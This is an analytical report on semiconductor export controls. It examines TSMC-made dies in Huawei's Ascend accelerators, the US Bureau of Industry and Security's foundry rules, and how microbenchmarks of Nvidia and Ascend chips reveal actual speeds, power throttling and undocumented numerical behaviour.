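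TSMC had not received a billion-dollar fine by early 2026. In February, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled with the equipment maker Applied Materials for about $252 million, which BIS (2026) called the second-highest penalty it had ever imposed. Seagate's was higher, so a billion-dollar fine for TSMC would have pushed Applied Materials into third place. The ranking does not rule out a much smaller settlement. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, which covers TSMC's dealings with Chinese designers in November 2026, mentions no settlement, but this is only weak evidence that the case remains open.

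### The 910C samples

The 910C, the successor to the 910B, joins two processor dies in one package. TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had received one and released initial analyses to some subscribers. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the main findings public on 3 October. TechInsights had found parts from all three companies in "multiple samples" and concluded that TSMC had made the processor dies. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK Hynix memory was found in separate samples.

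The teardown reported in Strom's *TSMC, Samsung components still found in Huawei's Ascend 910C* doesn't show that TSMC was still supplying Huawei in 2025, although the headline could suggest it. A factory can store finished dies for a long time before anyone packages them, and the microscope measurements that identify a die's process don't show when it was made. If Huawei had stockpiled TSMC dies through Sophgo and was still using them, we would expect to find them in a chip sold in 2025. The memory could also be old stock, since Chinese buyers had a reason to stock up before BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

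Some readers drew broader conclusions than the samples support. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the available evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea." That fairly describes the processor dies and memory in the chips that TechInsights opened. Bloomberg more carefully claimed foreign components in "at least some" of Huawei's leading processors.

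A few samples reveal little about 910Cs as a whole. If TSMC had made the dies for only 37 per cent of all 910Cs, a laboratory that picked three chips at random would still find TSMC dies in all three about one time in 20 (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, three out of three therefore rules out only shares below about 37 per cent. Ten out of ten would rule out shares below about 74 per cent. If the true share were near half, the laboratory would need about 100 random chips to estimate it to within ten percentage points, and it would have to destroy most of them.

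TechInsights' samples were almost certainly not random either. Outsiders get whichever accelerators they can, and several may come from one shipment. Early samples are especially likely to be unrepresentative, because a company with a stock of foreign dies would probably use them while its domestic supplier increased output. Samples from 2025 could all contain TSMC dies even if most of the 910Cs Huawei eventually makes do not. A better sample would include accelerators with different production dates and from different buyers.

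There is also evidence that Chinese factories make AI chips for Huawei. The think tank FDD (2026) notes reports that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is in line to take over some of SMIC's contracts for these chips, which implies that SMIC has such contracts. It is therefore risky to assume that no 910Cs contain SMIC dies, though the reports don't establish how many do.

### How many dies Huawei obtained

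The most specific estimate, from SemiAnalysis, the firm that later took apart the Kirin 9030, is that TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies that reached Huawei. Politicians and policy analysts have mostly been less precise. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote of "potentially millions" of chips. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, spoke of "massive, massive numbers" in ChinaTalk's *MORE Export Controls*, a January 2025 interview.

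The estimate that millions of TSMC dies reached Huawei relies on information about orders, not on the teardowns it is often mentioned with. Each package opened shows only that at least one more TSMC die reached Huawei.

A teardown gives the area of the die, which is one input to an estimate of how many dies were made. As an invented example, suppose a die measures 600 square millimetres, so that about 90 whole dies fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If 70 per cent of them work, each wafer yields 63 good dies, and 3 million good dies would take about 47,600 wafers. At a yield of 50 per cent, the same wafers would provide only 2.1 million. The estimate therefore also depends on wafer orders and yields, which a teardown doesn't reveal. TSMC knows how many wafers it shipped to Sophgo, so it should be able to give a much more accurate figure, which US investigators have presumably requested.

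If Huawei put all 2.9 million dies into 910Cs, which use two each, it could make at most 1.45 million accelerators. It would also need enough high-bandwidth memory for every package and would lose some dies in assembly. Any dies already used in 910Bs would reduce the total further. Analysts adding up China's computing power have to avoid counting the same dies both as a stockpile and as finished chips.

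### Counting transistors instead of trusting the designer

The Sophgo affair exposed a weakness in how foundries screened orders. Since 2023, the US government had advised them to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, whatever speed the customer claimed. For smaller designs, they had little evidence beyond the customer's claims.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules in January 2025, it explained why this had failed. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the performance limit. A contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the customer's design file, and even when it doesn't, a chip's performance can be hard to judge from the file. A customer can also order a die that falls just below the threshold and have another company combine it with others in a more powerful package.

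BIS decided to rely on a chip's manufacturing process and transistor count because manufacturers can check both themselves. The foundry knows which process it used, and the packaging company knows which dies went into the chip, so together they can work out the transistor count. BIS presumes, based on the process, that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip, and the transistor count is a way to overcome that presumption.

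The rule offered three ways out, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff summarises:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved or that meets its criteria for authorisation.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and certain other countries, and attests to the chip's characteristics.
- A packaging company on a BIS list does the packaging and makes the attestation.

The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. The list of packaging companies had 24, including TSMC. Companies headquartered in China can't join either list. BIS argued that they might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

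The packager attests to the number of transistors in the whole finished package, so a customer can't evade the limit of 30 billion by splitting a large design into smaller dies. Two dies of 25 billion transistors each would pass separately, but in one package they count as 50 billion and fail.

This makes cheating harder than it is with a declared speed, because a designer can leave a fast number format out of a data sheet but can't hide half the area of a die from the company that packages it. An outsider could also check the attestation later by opening the package and measuring the dies. However, a transistor count is only a rough guide to speed. It can catch large chips that are slow at AI work, and their designers then have to find another way to show that the chips are harmless.

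### Whether the rule was in force

For much of 2025 and 2026 it was unclear whether anyone had to follow the new procedure. The presumption only classified a chip as restricted. A separate regulation from the same week, the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send such a chip anywhere in the world, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. Without the worldwide requirement, a foundry could arguably treat a chip as restricted and still send it without a licence to a front company in a country that the older controls did not cover. Alper, reporting for Reuters, traces the uncertainty about the foundry rule to the administration's announcement.

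BIS gave conflicting indications of whether the rule was still in force. In April 2026, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for authorised designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December, which suggests that BIS still considered the rule in effect. But about a month later Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that foundries no longer had to apply the extra scrutiny, according to Quartz (2026). In July Warren complained that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had failed to confirm that the bureau was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) announced that its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, had asked Kessler to make clear that the rule remained in effect.

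A new BIS rule settled much of this on 19 November 2026 by formally repealing the AI Diffusion Rule and replacing the missing provision. Foundries and packagers now need a licence to ship a restricted advanced chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The same rule stopped the designers who had caused the most concern from relying on transistor counts. An attestation from the foundry or packager can no longer overcome the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in China, in several other groups of countries, or in one of five newly controlled countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorised. Designers elsewhere can apparently still use the count.

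The Straits Times reported that until November TSMC could check the computing power and other characteristics of a Chinese customer's design and make the chip if it fell outside the controls. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process under the old rules, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. TSMC has now told affected customers to get licences for anything at 16 nanometres or below. Without a licence, they can generally use only its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

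The US government has thus largely stopped accepting technical evidence about these designers' chips and gone back to judging the chips by who designed them. This is simpler to enforce, but it catches many harmless products. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* points out that chips from 16- and 14-nanometre processes are common in phones, televisions and cars. The approach also only partly solves the Sophgo problem, because a front company can lie about its owners as well as its chip. So TSMC's new guidance calls for closer checks on parent companies, shareholders and shipping routes, including for orders through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States and Europe.

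### China's action against TechInsights

On 9 October 2025, six days after the 910C findings became public, China added 14 foreign entities to its Unreliable Entity List, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures* (2025). TechInsights was one of them. The Commerce Ministry accused the entities, as a group, of military and technical cooperation with Taiwan, malicious statements about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. Only the last accusation obviously fits TechInsights' work of taking chips apart. The timing suggests a link with the 910C report, but the ministry announced a broad set of export controls the same day, so it may have planned the listing before the report came out.

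The listing bans people and organisations in China from doing business with TechInsights, and specifically from giving it data or sensitive information. It can't stop TechInsights from examining a chip that has already left the country, but it may have a larger effect on the people who supply samples. A reseller in China who helps TechInsights get an Ascend accelerator now takes a legal risk, and samples that come through fewer, more secretive sellers will be even less representative. It is unclear whether the listing is still in force.

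### What origin says about capacity, and about speed

The origin of the dies matters most for forecasts of how many AI chips China can make. Suppose Huawei sells 600,000 accelerators in a year, with two dies in each. An analyst who assumed that SMIC made all the dies would estimate its output at 1.2 million good dies a year. If two-thirds of them came from a TSMC stockpile, SMIC actually made only 400,000, enough for 200,000 accelerators. Sales would fall to that level once the stockpile ran out, unless SMIC had increased its output.

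SMIC may have been able to make a chip even if a teardown finds a TSMC die in it. Huawei may have bought from TSMC because its wafers were cheaper or had better yields, or because SMIC's lines were full. A SMIC die in the next sample would show that SMIC can make the part, but not how many it makes or discards. Capacity can also change faster than teardowns can track. FDD cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Hua Hong, too, had developed the capacity to produce 7-nanometre chips.

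Knowing where a die was made is not enough to determine its speed. TSMC and SMIC could manufacture very similar designs that run at different clock speeds or have different numbers of working matrix units, and Huawei could sell both under one name. Anyone who benchmarks a single 910C is therefore testing a chip from one factory, and may not know which. It would help to run the speed tests first and then open the same chip, because a chip can't be benchmarked after it has been opened.

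## Nvidia's tensor cores: measuring speed and undocumented number formats

Much of the published work on benchmarking AI chips concerns Nvidia's, because outsiders can buy or rent them and program them at a very low level. Researchers have tested each generation since Volta, which introduced tensor cores in 2017. The relevant later generations are Turing, Ampere (the A100), Ada (the L40S and the RTX 4090 gaming card), Hopper (the H100, H200 and H800) and Blackwell (the B200 and B300).

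### Timing a single instruction

An Nvidia processor contains many identical units called streaming multiprocessors, each with its own tensor cores. A program uses the tensor cores through instructions that each multiply two small matrices. One common instruction multiplies a 16-by-16 matrix by a 16-by-8 matrix, which takes 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 multiply-accumulates.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks*, timed this instruction on an A100. Their program reads the chip's cycle counter, runs the instruction many times in a loop and reads the counter again. They first ran one instruction at a time, and each took about 25 cycles. That is only about 83 multiply-accumulates per cycle, because a tensor core processes instructions in stages and running one at a time leaves most of the stages empty.

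They then filled the pipeline by running more instructions at once. A warp, a group of 32 threads, can issue several independent instructions without waiting for the results. One warp levelled off at 230 multiply-accumulates per cycle with three instructions in progress, because it can use only a quarter of the multiprocessor. Four warps with three instructions each reached about 900, and eight warps with two each reached 1,004. Adding more instructions beyond that only increased the waiting time. The measured peak was within 2 per cent of Nvidia's own figure of 1,024.

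The last step is to convert the result into operations per second. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) gives the numbers for the H800, a Hopper chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The chip's largest 16-bit instruction multiplies a 64-by-16 block by a 16-by-256 block and takes 128 cycles. The chip has 114 multiprocessors and an official clock speed of 1.62 billion cycles per second.

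- Work per instruction: 64 × 16 × 256 = 262,144 multiply-accumulates
- Work per cycle in one multiprocessor: 262,144 ÷ 128 = 2,048
- Whole chip: 2,048 × 2 × 114 × 1.62 billion ≈ 756 trillion operations per second

Nvidia advertises 756.5 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 12,100. This check is only partly independent because the tester measured the cycles but took the clock speed from Nvidia's documents. The tester can avoid this by timing the program in seconds, as the H800 researchers did for their speed measurements. The result then includes any slowing of the clock during the test.

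### From Volta to Blackwell

Most of the early studies of Volta and Turing that Sun and colleagues list timed Nvidia's software libraries. These tests measure the library and the hardware together, so either could cause a poor result. Two groups then timed individual instructions and also found that Nvidia's compiler split each Volta matrix instruction into a set of smaller machine instructions.

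The tensor cores in Nvidia's later Ampere chips don't support Volta's basic machine instruction, so the compiler sends the work to general-purpose circuits, which are about ten times slower. The program still gives an answer, so a tester who doesn't inspect the machine code could mistake the speed of those circuits for that of the tensor cores.

Hopper has a milder version of this problem. It can run the matrix instructions written for Ampere, but they reach only 62.9 per cent of its rated speed on average. The instructions Nvidia added for Hopper reach more than 95 per cent when the inputs are all zeros. An analyst who tested an H800 with older software might therefore think Nvidia had overstated its speed by more than half.

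The published measurements for Blackwell are harder to interpret. In *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025) report 3,851 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second on a B200. They describe this as 96.3 per cent of the theoretical peak, but they calculated that peak themselves, at about 4,000 trillion. Nvidia rates the chip at 4,500 trillion, according to the specifications collected by Chen (2026) in *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels*, so the B200 reached 86 per cent of Nvidia's figure.

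More strangely, they report 3,027 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, which Nvidia rates at 1,979 trillion for dense matrices. If the measurement were right, the H200's TPP would be at least 24,200, above the 21,000 limit in the January 2026 export rule. Its clock would also have to run about 53 per cent faster than the rating implies, unless its tensor cores do more work per cycle than Nvidia says.

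A counting error is much more likely. Another table in the same paper gives the B200's 8-bit speed as 1,925 trillion, exactly half the main figure, which suggests confusion over whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two. Halving the H200 figure gives 1,513 trillion, which is plausible for a chip under load. But halving the B200 figure gives 43 per cent of Nvidia's rating, which is implausibly low for this kind of test, so no single correction makes both results convincing. A regulator who received a measurement so far above the declared rating would need the test program and the raw timings before acting on it.

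Results for one Blackwell chip also may not apply to another. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) studied the generation using a gaming card, the RTX 5080. Data-centre chips such as the B200 have their own matrix instructions, and the B300 handles some formats very differently from the B200.

### Why one chip gives several speeds

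The H800 researchers repeated their tests with different input numbers and for different lengths of time. The table gives the results for 32-bit accumulators, in trillions of operations per second. The short tests ran each instruction 1,024 times, and the continuous tests ran it at least two billion times.

| Format | Nvidia's rating | Short test, zeros | Short test, random numbers | Continuous test, random numbers |
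|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 756.5 | 729 | 665 | 583 |
| 8-bit floating point | 1,513 | 1,448 | 1,417 | 1,202 |
| 8-bit integer | 1,513 | 1,449 | 1,442 | 1,285 |

Most of the decline comes from the card's power limit. Circuits use energy when they switch between 0 and 1, and multiplying zeros causes little switching. The card drew less than 200 watts with zeros but soon reached its 350-watt limit with random numbers. It then slowed its clock, which fell from the official 1,620 megahertz to 1,260 in the 16-bit test. The chip does not appear to have skipped the zeros, because the instruction took 128 cycles with either kind of input.

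The choice of test makes a large difference for a regulator. The continuous 16-bit result gives a TPP of about 9,300, 23 per cent less than the declared rating. If an export limit were 10,000, this test alone would not show that the H800 exceeded it.

A tester who records the clock speed can explain most of the difference. The chip performed 583 trillion operations per second at 1,260 megahertz, which scales to 750 trillion at 1,620 megahertz, within 1 per cent of the rating. So the tensor cores were doing nearly all their rated work in each cycle, and the chip fell short mainly because its clock ran slower.

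It is unclear which clock speed this correction should use. With zeros as input, the H800 ran its 8-bit integer test at 1,755 megahertz and reached 1,533 trillion operations per second, slightly more than Nvidia advertises. At that clock speed, its theoretical 16-bit rate would be about 819 trillion and its TPP about 13,100. The RTX 4090 in the same study exceeded its 16-bit rating by about 8 per cent because it ran faster than its official boost clock. The US rules are based on the theoretical maximum, but a chip's highest clock speed depends partly on settings that the maker or the owner can change.

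Power limits affect newer chips too. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found in *Joule is FLOP* that large matrix multiplications on a B200 keep the tensor cores busy for about 95 per cent of cycles and routinely reach the power limit of about 1,000 watts. Once a chip is at its limit, the time a calculation takes is roughly the energy it uses divided by the power allowed. Moving data uses energy, so it slows the chip down even when the tensor cores never have to wait for the data.

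Liu and colleagues wrote a program for one 8-bit multiplication that took 0.6 per cent more cycles than the best one in Nvidia's library but ran 5.2 per cent faster, because it used less energy and so let the chip keep a higher clock speed. Across 60 matrix shapes, their programs beat the library's best by an average of 4.9 per cent on the B200 and 6.6 per cent on a version of the H100. Even a careful benchmark built on Nvidia's own software can therefore understate what the chip can sustain by several per cent.

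Measuring tools can also change the result. Nvidia's profiler, Nsight Compute, locks the clock at a fixed base speed by default, which makes measurements repeatable but hides any slowdown when the chip reaches its power limit. Switching on the chip's hardware counters also changes its power draw. Liu and colleagues therefore measured power and clock speed with the counters off and collected the counts in a separate run.

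Input data can affect speed enough to spoil a comparison between chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training language models, describes tests on the B300 in which changing only the input values cut the time of a matrix multiplication by up to 21 per cent. For grouped multiplications, which handle several matrices together, the reduction was 16 to 39 per cent. The tests did not establish the cause. Power is an obvious candidate given the H800 results, but memory behaviour may also have contributed. The report recommends using identical input values in every comparison and warns against benchmarks that reserve memory for a matrix without filling it, because the input values are then uncontrolled.

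### What rounding errors reveal

Nvidia publishes little about how its tensor cores do arithmetic, and they generally don't follow the IEEE floating-point standard. A tester can work out the details without opening the chip, by choosing inputs whose correct answer is known and checking the last few digits of the result. Khattak and Mikaitis, two researchers at the University of Leeds, used this method to build software models of the tensor cores in eleven Nvidia chips (*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, 2025).

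To find the width of the accumulator, the tester sets one product to 1 and two others to the same tiny number. If the tiny numbers are too small for the accumulator, they are lost and the result is exactly 1. The tester starts with numbers small enough to be lost and increases them until the result changes. For 8-bit floating-point inputs on Hopper, the result first changed at 2⁻¹³, so the accumulator keeps 13 binary digits after the point, although the 32-bit output format has room for 23.

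A similar test shows how the chip rounds. The tester adds three-quarters of the smallest step that the output can represent. The result goes up by one step if the chip rounds to the nearest value, and stays the same if it truncates (drops the extra digits). Khattak and Mikaitis found that the tensor cores truncate when producing 32-bit outputs from shorter inputs, but round to nearest when producing 16-bit outputs.

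The order of addition can also affect the answer. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁻⁵³ is half the gap between 1 and the next larger number. If a chip adds 2⁻⁵³ to 1, the sum rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it adds another 2⁻⁵³. If it adds the two small numbers first, they make 2⁻⁵², which is large enough to increase the sum when added to 1. Khattak and Mikaitis tried these three numbers in every possible order on an A100. Only the arrangement with 1 as the last product gave the larger answer, so the chip must add the products one at a time, beginning with the running total.

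For AI developers, the most important of these findings is Hopper's narrow accumulator. If a program adds 16,384 products of 2⁻¹⁴ each to a running total of 1, the correct answer is 2, but Hopper's 8-bit mode drops every product and returns 1. The B200 keeps 25 binary digits after the point in the same mode and would return 2. A program can reduce the error on Hopper by periodically moving partial totals into ordinary 32-bit registers, though this slows it somewhat.

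The Chinese developer DeepSeek ran into this limitation on the H800. Khattak and Mikaitis cite its 2024 technical report on the V3 model, which addresses the problem. The limitation thus mattered in practice to a developer training a large model, although the advertised speed does not reflect it.

Because TPP ignores the accumulator's width, two chips with the same score may give 8-bit results of quite different quality. The width can also affect speed. On the RTX 4090, 16-bit multiplication ran half as fast with a 32-bit accumulator as with a 16-bit one, while on the A100 the choice made almost no difference. A tester who tried only the 32-bit accumulator on an RTX 4090 would measure half of its top 16-bit speed.

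### Four things a hidden precision mode could mean

People who suspect that a chip has a hidden precision mode could mean an undocumented instruction, an undisclosed speed, an undisclosed internal precision or a software trick, and the evidence for each is very different.

Nvidia fully documents PTX, an intermediate language for programmers, but not SASS, the machine code that its compiler produces from PTX, so a chip can have instructions with no public description. Khattak and Mikaitis found one on the L40S, where the documented PTX instruction for 8-bit floating point compiles to a machine instruction missing from Nvidia's list for that generation. Nvidia had already announced the 8-bit format, however. None of the studies discussed here found an instruction for a number format that Nvidia had kept secret, so the existence of such instructions remains conjecture.

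An instruction's name can also be misleading about the hardware that runs it. Hopper and the B200 accept an older 8-bit instruction, but they convert the numbers to 16 bits and use the 16-bit circuits. Khattak and Mikaitis confirmed this from the machine code and from an unusual pattern in the order of addition. Timing this instruction would therefore reveal little about the chip's real 8-bit speed, and measuring that speed on Hopper requires its newer instruction.

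Researchers have measured speeds that Nvidia does not publish or explain, but these speeds are low. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) measures 1.85 trillion 64-bit operations per second on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation card whose data sheet gives no 64-bit figure. That gives a TPP of only 118, far below the TPP calculated from the card's 8-bit speed. On the A100, Sun and colleagues found that one instruction for sparse matrices reached only about two-thirds of its expected speed, for reasons Nvidia does not document.

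An undisclosed speed would matter for export controls if it exceeded the declared rating. These studies contain no convincing example of this, apart from small excesses caused by faster clocks. The H200 result from Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran would be an example if it were correct, but it is poor evidence because their figures are inconsistent.

Probing has clearly shown that a chip can have an undisclosed internal precision. The best example is Hopper's 13-digit accumulator, and anyone with access to the chip can repeat the test. The accumulator makes the chip less accurate than its 32-bit output format suggests, but does not give it any hidden speed.

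Researchers have also shown that software can use low-precision tensor cores to do high-precision arithmetic. The method resembles long multiplication, in which a person who can multiply only single digits works out 37 × 42 by adding 30 × 40, 30 × 2, 7 × 40 and 7 × 2. The software splits each long number into short ones, multiplies the pieces on the tensor cores and adds up the results. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* uses a more elaborate version to perform 64-bit matrix multiplication on circuits for 4-bit numbers.

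Emulation can make a chip much more useful for scientific work, but simply splitting long numbers into shorter pieces cannot raise its TPP. The RTX PRO 6000 is rated at 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,000 × 4 = 8,000. Splitting each 64-bit number into 16 pieces requires 16 × 16 = 256 short multiplications for every long one. Ignoring overheads, the card could then do about 7.8 trillion 64-bit operations per second. That is four times its native 64-bit speed, but the TPP is only 7.8 × 64 ≈ 500, because the numbers are 16 times longer while each multiplication takes 256 times as much work. More efficient schemes need fewer multiplications, so they reduce TPP less.

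Emulation complicates the search for hardware modes. Chen notes that researchers have reproduced 8-bit integer multiplication exactly on 4-bit tensor cores, so a correct 8-bit answer does not prove that a chip has 8-bit circuits. The tester also has to check the machine code or show that the multiplication runs too fast to be emulated.

### Why a search can miss a mode

A tester can easily overlook a mode that the maker has disclosed, as the B300 shows. The B200 processes 8-bit integers as fast as 8-bit floating-point numbers, at 4,500 trillion operations per second. According to Nvidia's documents, the B300 has the same 8-bit floating-point speed but processes 8-bit integers at only about 150 trillion operations per second, roughly a thirtieth as fast. Chen examined the documents and software but did not measure a chip, and in August 2026 knew of no independent measurement of the integer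 speed.

Nvidia left the 8-bit integer version out of Blackwell's new family of matrix instructions on the B300, but an older integer instruction still works. A test that looks for 8-bit integer hardware by checking whether a program uses the new instructions would therefore wrongly suggest that the hardware is missing. Chen recommends counting integer matrix instructions of any kind.

A tester who relied on popular software might also get the wrong answer. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, loads an 8-bit integer model onto a B300 but stops with an error when it tries to run the model. Chen found a setting that should avoid the error by selecting different code, but tested it only on an older chip. vLLM also changes quickly. During the audit, the version users got when they requested the latest release changed from 0.23.0 to 0.27.1 within hours.

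A secret mode would be harder to find than this, because without documentation the tester might not know the instruction's code or the layout of its inputs. The maker could also disable the instruction unless special firmware is loaded. Testing with the ordinary firmware would then never reveal the mode. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has done this, but the published benchmarks can't rule it out.

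Numerical tests can miss details in similar ways. Khattak and Mikaitis first built their models from tests aimed at features they already suspected. On random 16-bit inputs, the models' results differed from the real chips' results in 22.5 per cent of cases for the V100, the original Volta chip, and 13 per cent for the H100. One cause was that the chip stores the products 1.5 × 1.5 and 1 × 2.25 differently before addition, so they could lead to different totals even though both equal 2.25.

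They corrected the models, but a GitHub user then reported another mismatch involving extremely small numbers. The final models matched the chips in every test, including runs of up to 100 million random inputs. But a single 8-bit operation with 16 pairs of numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, so the tests would almost certainly miss a behaviour triggered by one particular combination.

Physical limits still constrain what a hidden mode could do. A mode that greatly increased a chip's speed would need more power, as well as circuits to do the extra work, which would take up area on the die. The H800 already slows down at its 350-watt limit when running its published formats, so a faster mode of similar efficiency could not run for long unless someone raised the limit. But a chip such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to fall under US export limits, may have circuits and power to spare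 because it is sold well below the capability of its design.

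## Checking the Ascend 910 series against its advertised performance

Huawei builds its Ascend chips largely from copies of one core, so an outsider can calculate a peak speed from a few numbers:

peak speed = enabled cores × multiply-accumulates per core per cycle × 2 × clock speed

A photograph of the die shows how many cores it has, but not how many are switched on. To learn the rest, an analyst needs either Huawei's documents or a working chip to test.

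### The original Ascend 910

The design of the first Ascend 910 is unusually well documented because Huawei's engineers presented it at the Hot Chips conference. *DaVinci*, their slide deck (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019), describes a chip with 32 cores. The cube unit in each core multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks of 16-bit numbers in one cycle, which takes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 multiply-accumulates.

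- One core, per cycle: 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 operations
- All 32 cores, per cycle: 8,192 × 32 = 262,144 operations
- At 1 billion cycles per second: about 262 trillion operations per second

Huawei advertised 256 trillion operations per second for the Ascend 910, about 2 per cent less than the 262 trillion calculated from 32 cores at 8.192 trillion each. The difference is probably rounding, because Huawei's slides list 8 trillion per core, and 32 × 8 = 256. The advertised speed gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,096, and the calculated speed gives 4,194.

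The clock speed is the least certain input. TechInsights gives it as 1.0 GHz, and although the slides don't list a clock speed for the cores, their cache figures allow a rough check. Each core reads from the chip's shared cache at 128 billion bytes per second through a connection 1,024 bits (128 bytes) wide, which is one full-width transfer per cycle if the core runs at 1 GHz. The slides also list a 2 GHz clock, but this is for the network that connects the cores. Using it in the formula by mistake would give 524 trillion operations per second.

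Counting cores is also more reliable than judging performance by die size, because the 32 cube units, each 1.6 by 1.2 millimetres, cover about 61 of the compute die's 456 square millimetres.

### Uncertain core counts in the 910B and 910C

Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). Researchers therefore take its peak speed from Huawei's software, server data sheets or each other, and their figures differ.

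*Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete set of figures. It lists 20 cores and 294.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the 910B, and 25 cores and 378.9 trillion for each of the 910C's two dies. If each core still does 4,096 multiply-accumulates per cycle, the clock speeds must be 1.80 GHz for the 910B and 1.85 GHz for the 910C. Such round numbers suggest that the peaks were calculated with the same formula. If so, repeating the calculation only checks that the figures are consistent and can't confirm that they are true.

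Other papers give the 910B peaks ranging from 256 to 400 trillion:

- *AscendFHE* (2026) lists 295 trillion for a version called the 910B3, a figure derived from CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips.
- *Ascend-SpMM* (2026) lists 280 trillion for the Atlas 800I A2, which also has 20 matrix cores. They would have to run at about 1.71 GHz.
- *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026) gives 256 trillion, the same as the original 910.
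- *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* uses about 400 trillion, from a third-party compilation that credits a teardown analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

With 20 cores, a 910B would need a clock of 2.44 GHz to reach 400 trillion operations per second. The estimate may count cores that Huawei switches off or describe a faster version of the chip. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* gives an error range of only 6 per cent either way, and all the other published figures fall outside it.

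These differences can change a chip's legal status. At 294.9 trillion operations per second, the 910B has a TPP of 4,718, just below a limit of 4,800. One more core at the same clock speed would raise its TPP to about 4,950. A slightly faster clock would also be enough to reach the limit, because 20 cores reach 4,800 at only 1.83 GHz. Knowing that a chip is a 910B is therefore not enough to tell which side of the limit it falls on.

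Sources also disagree about how many matrix cores each die of the 910C has. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which describes a Huawei system of 384 chips, gives 24 rather than 25. The paper calls the chip the "Ascend 910", but this is the two-die chip, not the 2019 product. The 24 is unlikely to be a misprint, since the paper also describes software that reduces the cores available to one task from 24 to 16. *AMLA* (2025), which describes a faster program for part of a language model, also gives 24.

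Both counts may be right for different products. Xue and colleagues used servers with four 910Cs each, while the CloudMatrix384 servers hold eight. Huawei could have enabled 25 cores per die for one product and 24 for the other. At 1.85 GHz, having one fewer core per die would reduce the package's peak from 758 trillion to 727 trillion operations per second, and its TPP from about 12,100 to 11,600.

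The 910B's 20 cores could have a similar explanation. Xue and colleagues list the same amount of shared cache and high-bandwidth memory for a 910B as for one die of a 910C. That would be consistent with Huawei selling one die design with different numbers of cores enabled, but a redesigned die could also have the same cache. Photographs of both dies would show whether they share a design.

### Measurements of matrix multiplication

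Xue and colleagues at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, also measured the chips. They don't work at Huawei, though the company could still have helped them. After a warm-up, they timed each large 16-bit matrix multiplication at least three times and averaged the results. The 910B reached 259 trillion operations per second, and one die of the 910C reached about 324 trillion.

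Huawei ran the CloudMatrix384 tests on its own cloud service, with software it had optimised together with SiliconFlow, a Chinese company, so the tests are not independent. For 8-bit integer matrix multiplication on one die, the paper gives the speed only as a share of the peak, between 77.4 and 82.7 per cent depending on matrix shape. A reader can calculate the peak from another table, which gives 5,655 tokens per second for a chip and 3.76 tokens per second for each trillion operations of its rated speed. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the chip, or 750 trillion for each of its two dies.

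The table shows speeds in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Format | Calculated or rated peak | Measured | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 16-bit floating point | 295 | 259 | 88% |
| 910C, one die | 16-bit floating point | 379 | 324 | 86% |
| 910C, one die | 8-bit integer | about 750 | 580–620 | 77–83% |

Nvidia's H800 reached 88 per cent of its 16-bit rating in a short test with random numbers and 77 per cent in a continuous one. The shortfall on the Ascend chips is therefore ordinary, and Huawei's ratings look no more inflated than Nvidia's. Slow memory is not the main cause of the shortfall in the CloudMatrix384 tests, because the chips moved at most 327 billion bytes per second to and from memory, about a fifth of what it can supply.

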